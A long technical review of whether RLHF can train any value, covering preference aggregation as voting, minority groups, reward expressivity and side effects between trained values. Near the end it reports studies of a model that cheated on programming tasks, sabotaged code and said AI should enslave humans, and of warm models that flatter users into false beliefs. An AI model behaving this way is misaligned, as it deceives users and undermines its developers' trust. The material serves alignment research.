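$$\text{loss} \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)}{\beta^2}$$

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C collects constants that depend on the model. The bound rises as the group gets smaller or more distinctive, and as β falls.

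They tested this with GPT-4 playing raters from two groups. When the groups were equal in size, one reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, which is worse than chance. Training on this last reward model would therefore tend to move the policy away from what the minority wanted.

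MaxMin-RLHF starts with one reward model per group and no information about which raters belong to which group. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its raters' choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and runs PPO with that group's reward model.

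When the majority was ten times larger than the minority, the minority preferred the single-reward model's answers to the untrained model's only 45% of the time across three pairs of groups. MaxMin-RLHF raised this to 57%, and raised the majority's figure from 55% to 57%. The tests used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so a two-point difference means little. The minority's gain is more convincing because it appeared in all three pairs.

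Using this method for social values raises two difficulties. First, each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a group whose scale happens to start higher might never count as the worst off. The developer has to decide how to put the groups on one scale. Second, the method protects a minority regardless of what that minority wants. If the smaller group enjoys answers that show contempt for immigrants, training for the worst-off group gives that preference more weight than a single reward model would.

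### Every method of combining judgements is a voting rule

Suppose raters compare three wedding toasts, one teasing, one warm and one dull. Six in ten rank the teasing toast first, the warm one second and the dull one last. The other four in ten dislike teasing, and rank the warm toast first, the dull one second and the teasing one last.

If the developer collects only comparisons between teasing and warm toasts, this is the 60–40 case again. With β at 0.1 and an even start, the model writes the teasing toast 98% of the time. If the developer instead collects equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, from raters with the same preferences, the Bradley–Terry fit puts the warm toast 0.3 points above the teasing one, and the model writes the warm toast about 95% of the time.

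This happens because, when each pair of answers is compared equally often, the formula ranks answers by the sum of their win rates. The warm toast beats the teasing one 40% of the time and the dull one every time, which adds up to 1.4. The teasing toast beats each of the others 60% of the time, which adds up to 1.2. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that this ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

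The warm toast may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, but it won because a dull toast that nobody wanted was among the options. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argues that when raters really disagree, fitting a reward model aggregates their preferences as well as producing a statistical estimate. DPO has the same problem because it combines everyone's judgements into one policy.

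Other rules give other results from the same rankings:

| Rule | Teasing | Warm | Dull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model, β at 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| One reward model, with Xiao's bonus for variety | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| The toast that beats each rival by majority vote | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The favourite of a rater drawn at random | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| The best result for the worse-off group | 33% | 67% | 0% |

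The last row gives each group's first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0 points and ignores the penalty.

Researchers have proposed training methods along most of these lines. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several, including MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. The survey says these methods make the voting rule more explicit, but that some are not yet settled practice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the random rater as its main example of a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

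A majority winner may not exist, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that, for preferences in general, the probability of a cycle somewhere approaches one as the number of raters grows. Real opinions have more structure, so cycles may be less common in practice.

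All five rows of the table use the same human judgements, but the algorithm determines whose preferences prevail. This is strong evidence against the idea that the values are all in the data.

### Keeping disagreement within the standard method

Developers discard some information about disagreement before training, when they reduce several ratings to one verdict. They can avoid this without changing the loss function. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts related to gender. People rating the same answer on a five-point scale differed in 85% of cases, including cases where they differed by only one point.

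They then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for using only the answers on which everyone agreed. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229. Averaging leaves only one rating per answer, as majority voting does, so extra training examples can't be the only reason that keeping every rating worked better than a majority vote. The range of opinion seems to contain useful information. But the experiment measured only toxicity, so it doesn't show whether the finished models served people with minority views any better.

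### Several values in one model

Values can also conflict, as when the more helpful of two answers is also the more harmful. In recent methods, developers often train a separate model for each value and then merge the models. They do this by adding together the changes that each training run made to the network's parameters, choosing how much weight to give each run.

The changes can interfere with each other. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, add a term to the DPO loss that penalises statistical dependence between each new set of changes and the earlier ones. They then merge the changes using many different weightings and keep each merged model unless another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, filter the data instead of changing the loss. They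 score each comparison with a separate reward model for each value and discard it if the scores conflict too strongly over which answer is better.

Both papers report better trade-offs than earlier methods. But filtering removes the comparisons the model could have learned from about which value should take priority, so whoever sets the weights decides that instead. Two developers with the same comparisons could therefore produce models with different priorities.

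### Goals that no reward of the standard form can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals can't be expressed by the kind of reward reinforcement learning normally uses, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on what the agent did before. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No such reward makes always moving in any one of the four directions better than every other way of behaving, for all four directions at once.

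A two-choice version shows why. Suppose a developer wants a model to write one story about a nurse and one about an engineer, with one woman and one man, and doesn't mind which is which. Let N and E be the rewards for the two stories, with w for a woman and m for a man. Both acceptable combinations must earn the highest possible total, T:

$$N_w + E_m = T, \qquad N_m + E_w = T$$

Adding these equations and regrouping gives (N_w + E_w) + (N_m + E_m) = 2T. Neither bracketed sum can exceed T, so both must equal T. A pair of women or a pair of men therefore earns as much as one of each. A model that chose a woman or a man at random for each story would produce one of each only half the time.

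The proof covers only agents that always act the same way in the same situation, and rewards with no memory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites later work by Abel's group in which a richer description of the situation, such as a record of earlier moves, resolves the difficulty. RLHF normally scores a whole answer, so a rater can easily judge consistency within it, but the problem returns when the goal concerns separate conversations. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies three more classes of goals that are hard to express with this kind of reward: those with several objectives, those that depend on attitudes to risk, and those about what an agent could do as well as what it does.

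### Judging batches of answers

Defenders of the general view can reasonably reply that raters don't have to judge one answer at a time. A developer could show raters two batches of 20 continuations of "The nurse said that" and ask which batch is better balanced. A reward model can learn to score batches the same way it scores single answers.

Suppose a batch loses points in proportion to the squared distance between its share of "he" and one half. If the model writes "he" with probability p, the average loss for a batch of n answers is proportional to

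$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\Big(p - \frac{1}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4n}$$

When n is 1, the first term is zero and the loss is the same for every p, so judgements of single answers can't correct the imbalance. When n is 20, the first term has 95% of its full strength and the loss is smallest at an even split, whatever the starting model's split. The usual penalty still pulls the model back towards its starting split. If β is 0.1 and a batch with only one sex scores a point less than a balanced one, the nurse model ends up at about 47% "he" if the developer averages the penalty over the 20 answers, but only about 23% if the developer sums it. The developer therefore has to keep the penalty weak relative to the batch's score, but doesn't have to work out the right preference for each occupation in advance.

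Scoring answers in batches requires some changes. Raters have to read far more text, and the training program has to work out how much each answer contributed to its batch's score. DPO would also need a new loss, because its current one scores a batch by adding up the scores of the separate answers, and that sum can favour more men or fewer men but not an equal number.

Defenders can also say that most of the modified methods still learn from human feedback. This is true of MaxMin-RLHF, which uses ordinary comparisons and PPO, but not of Khalifa and colleagues' method, in which the developer sets the target share directly. If RLHF includes every method that learns from people's judgements, it is general-purpose almost by definition, but the claim that it works for any value "without modification" no longer holds.

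In these cases, reinforcement learning from human feedback is fully general-purpose only in the weakest of the three senses, that the same update rule will run on comparisons about anything. The stronger claim, that new judgements are enough to move a model towards a new target, holds at best for targets that a rater can recognise in a single answer and on which raters mostly agree. Not demeaning people by race or sex is largely such a target, but representing them in fair proportion and giving due weight to a minority of raters are not. The strongest claim, that the same procedure works equally well for every target, is false even for pronouns, because an even split requires a different preference from raters for each occupation.

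## Whether one value can be trained without moving others

Training towards a target may change behaviour that the developer meant to leave alone, even when raters can recognise the target in a single answer and mostly agree about it. Researchers call this spillover, and it can be welcome. Scott Alexander, for example, expected that punishing racism would also reduce sexism. But it can also damage something the developer wanted to keep. In the 49-value experiment, untrained values moved more than half as far as the trained one.

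### From gender to race, and to appearance

The closest test of Alexander's hope ran in the opposite direction, from sexism to racism. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three open models with DPO on comparisons about gender alone. They then tested the models for other kinds of bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. Half the questions give no relevant evidence, so the right answer is "not answerable". The other half include evidence that settles the matter, such as bad reviews of one teacher.

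The researchers turned 3,847 gender questions into 7,694 comparisons by pairing the right answer with each of the two wrong ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after training.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender (not used in training) | +20.7 | +15.2 | +4.4 |
| Race | +16.1 | +7.5 | +1.4 |
| Physical appearance, with evidence | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |
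| Physical appearance, without evidence | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

All three models improved on questions about race, both with and without evidence, even though they had seen no comparisons about race. On questions about physical appearance, they improved when the question contained evidence but got worse when it didn't, more often picking one of the two people without grounds. Every model's average score for appearance still rose, so a developer who looked only at averages would have missed this decline.

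The models may have learned more about using evidence than about gender from the comparisons. Before training, Mistral correctly answered 89% of the gender questions that gave no evidence but only 60% of those that did, probably because it was too cautious to name anyone. Training made the models more willing to name someone, and on questions about appearance they seem to have become too willing. Since the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, some of the carry-over to race may also be skill at this kind of question. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two.

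Some other methods of reducing one bias have made others worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, made 160 attempts to reduce one bias at a time in ten models, by editing the models' weights or internal activity or by adding an instruction to the prompt. They scored each model on both coherence and freedom from stereotypes. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of attempts, while scores for other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks. Since most of these interventions failed at their own target, the damage may be due more to crude methods than to links between biases. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that training small, older models such as BERT against gender and race bias also reduced bias about nationality and religion.

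### Fifteen values and more validation

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects across a wider range of targets. They trained models for empathy, creativity, honesty, curiosity, fairness, personalisation, legality, engagement, privacy, open-mindedness, humour, justice, discretion, deception and violence. An AI labelled the values expressed by each answer in four public collections of comparisons. For each target, the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it and marked that answer as preferred, reversing the original label if necessary. They then ran DPO on eight models from the Olmo, Llama and Mistral families.

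Training a model for one value also strengthened related values. Models trained for justice also expressed fairness, and models trained for creativity also expressed innovation. This is unsurprising because the values in each pair are so close in meaning. The effects on safety were less predictable. Training for empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more harmful requests, and training for violence or deception made them refuse fewer. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence did.

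Training for each of the 15 values, including deception and violence, made the models express more empathy and validation on average. Validation means affirming a user's opinions and feelings as legitimate. The researchers show these increases in a chart but don't give figures in the text. They also conclude that the models became more sycophantic, but they inferred this from the rise in validation and did not test whether the models agreed with false claims. A model can tell a student it's natural to be upset about an exam without agreeing that the exam was unfair.

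It's also unclear how much training contributed to the side effects, because the researchers measured them by comparing the original model with one that combined training and a system prompt telling it to express the value. The table shows how often two versions of Mistral Nemo expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

| Version | Original | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
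| Text predictor | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Finished chat model | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the chat model, the prompt caused nearly all of the change in the target, so it may also have caused most of the side effects.

### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested sycophancy more directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the results.

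The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, with error rates 7.43 percentage points higher on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the harder conditions.) The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

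Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any fine-tuning would have raised error rates. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the resulting error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but one kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The rise in errors was therefore fairly specific to warmth training, and the usual tests would mostly not have detected it.

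The warmth study used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that raters who reward warmth would cause the same errors. Arora and colleagues contrast it with their own DPO training, which had little effect on question-answering benchmarks, but the contrast is weakened because they didn't test models with sad or mistaken users. Both teams did use TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The warm models' error rate on it rose by 8.4 points, while two of Arora's three chat models improved slightly on average across the 15 values. Arora and colleagues think this is because their comparisons came from collections designed to improve answers, whereas the warm replies were written only to be warm. If they are right, choosing better data could let a developer make a model kinder without making it less accurate.

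### Putting a number on side effects

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) propose a way to measure how closely values move together. They wrote 29,568 test items, each describing an action that supports or violates one of 56 specific values. They grouped these values into ten broad ones, such as security, power and hedonism. The models rated the actions on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores between −1 and 1.

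Let δ_s(w) be the change in the score for value w in situation s after training or prompting, and let Gain(v) be the average change in the target value v. The average side effect on w, per unit of progress on the target, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_s[\delta_s(w)]}{|\text{Gain}(v)|}$$

If security rises by 0.2 and hedonism falls by 0.1, the side effect on hedonism is −0.5.

The "tax" itself measures something else, which is whether two values change in the same situations. For every pair of values u and w, Chen and Shen calculate the rank correlation R_uw between their changes across situations. They then combine the correlations into a single number for the whole system of ten values:

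$$\text{nVAT} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{u,w} R_{uw}^2}$$

As written, this formula can't give less than 1, because every value correlates perfectly with itself. The reported figures run from 0.09 to 0.16, so the researchers presumably left out these self-correlations. If so, a tax of 0.12 means the changes in two different values typically have a correlation of 0.04, which is very weak.

Most of the experiments steered four models by putting examples in the prompt. Gains on the target value ranged from −0.18, where steering backfired, to 0.83, but the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. It was 0.13 for both Gemini, whose gain was 0.83, and GPT-4o-mini, whose gain was −0.18. This narrow range is more striking than the result Chen and Shen emphasise, that similar gains can come with different taxes.

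The test covered only one model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen trained to place less value on power. DPO's best gain was 0.125, with a tax (unintended change in other values) of 0.131. Supervised fine-tuning's best gain was 0.029, with a tax of 0.112. The paper's text describes fine-tuning as achieving the higher gain, but its results table shows the opposite. In this small test, preference training changed the target value more than fine-tuning did, but it also changed the other values slightly more.

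Training can change a model in ways a developer doesn't want even when the tax is low. If training lowered a model's respect for privacy by the same amount in every situation, the change would add nothing to the correlations. The tax also counts welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so a model that became less sexist as it became less racist would score worse than one that only became less racist.

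Some values seem to be linked before anyone tries to train them. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) changed models' priorities by prompting alone and found that certain values, such as privacy and respect, were correlated. The pattern of correlations was more similar between large models from different families than between small models from the same family.

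### From insecure code to general malice

A preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), connects its results to a more alarming kind of spillover, in which training on bad advice or insecure code makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions.

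Betley and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as flawed, but the model did not become malicious. The malice in the original version apparently came from the model learning what sort of assistant would slip bad code to someone who trusted it, rather than from learning to write bad code.

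That experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers reported emergent misalignment in a reasoning model after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. They also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its behaviour.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code, although the training had not rewarded malice. Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. More varied RLHF prompts helped. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating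 was acceptable, it still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

In both cases the harmful rewards came from automatic graders rather than people comparing answers, so the results are indirect evidence about human feedback. But raters can also reward an answer for the wrong reason, such as a confident bluff they didn't catch, and there is no obvious reason for that reward to affect a policy differently.

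### Helpful against harmless

The best-known conflict between two targets is between helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that a reward model trained mainly on their helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on their harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. This makes sense because a rater judging helpfulness prefers the answer that does what the user asked, which is the more harmful answer when the user asks for help robbing a bank.

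Training on a mixture of the two sets largely solved the problem. A reward model can learn to reward complying with a request for a recipe and penalise complying with a request for a robbery plan. Larger reward models did better on both sets at once and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. RLHF also lowered small models' scores on many standard tests of general ability but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues therefore warned that research on small models alone could mislead. That warning applies to the DPO experiments by Paraschou and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and Chen and Shen, which trained models of 4 to 13 billion parameters.

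Developers have since stopped relying on the mixture alone. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used the safety score whenever the prompt looked risky or the answer scored badly on safety. In 2024, OpenAI's rule-based rewards penalised needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions. This method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within OpenAI's safety policy, rather than training the model to decide whether to comply fully or refuse. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework might get general safety information instead of exact instructions or a flat refusal. OpenAI reported that this made the model both safer and more helpful.

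The conflict has become much milder, but reducing it took more than three years of work on this one pair of values, including changes to both the reward and the data.

### Better data, or a separate job for each value

People who regard RLHF as general-purpose can argue that spillover between values comes from the model's concepts, not from the algorithm. If the model's representations of two values overlap, any method that changes one is likely to change the other, as prompting and supervised fine-tuning both do. The remedy is to add comparisons that keep the second value unchanged.

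How much extra data this takes depends on the overlap. Suppose one batch of gender comparisons raises a model's score for gender by 10 points and lowers its score for appearance by 4, a batch of appearance comparisons does the reverse, and the effects add up. To raise gender by 10 points and leave appearance unchanged, a developer needs about 1.2 batches of gender comparisons and 0.5 of appearance comparisons, which is two thirds more data than raising gender alone would take. If each batch lowers the other score by 8 points, the total rises to five batches. If each lowers it by 10, no mixture works, because every gain on one value comes with an equal loss on the other.

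Two results suggest that one value can be trained without moving others, and neither required a new theory of the value in question. Helpfulness and harmlessness seemed inseparable until reward models learned to distinguish the prompts for each. In the insecure-code experiment, changing the user's stated purpose was enough to stop the spillover.

People who regard RLHF as specialised can reply that somebody has to find a side effect before they can correct it. It would be hard to guess from the word "gender" that training on it would hurt answers about physical appearance, or from "creativity" that training on it would lead to fewer refusals than training for violence. In the 49-value experiment, written descriptions of the values were almost no help in predicting side effects either. Checking how training on each of those values affects every other would mean 2,352 results, and many values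 aren't on the list.

This is a strong argument that the training takes work, though automated tests make much of that work easy. The side effects in the 49-value experiment were also very similar across starting models, so a developer may be able to reuse others' findings. The argument is weaker as evidence that some values cannot be trained, because none of these experiments found two values that better data could not separate.

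Deciding which side effects to correct is harder to automate. If training for honesty also makes a model refuse more requests, a company that sells a tutor for children may welcome the change, while one that sells a research tool for toxicologists may consider it damage. The two companies would then need different comparisons for further training, even though their measurements are the same.
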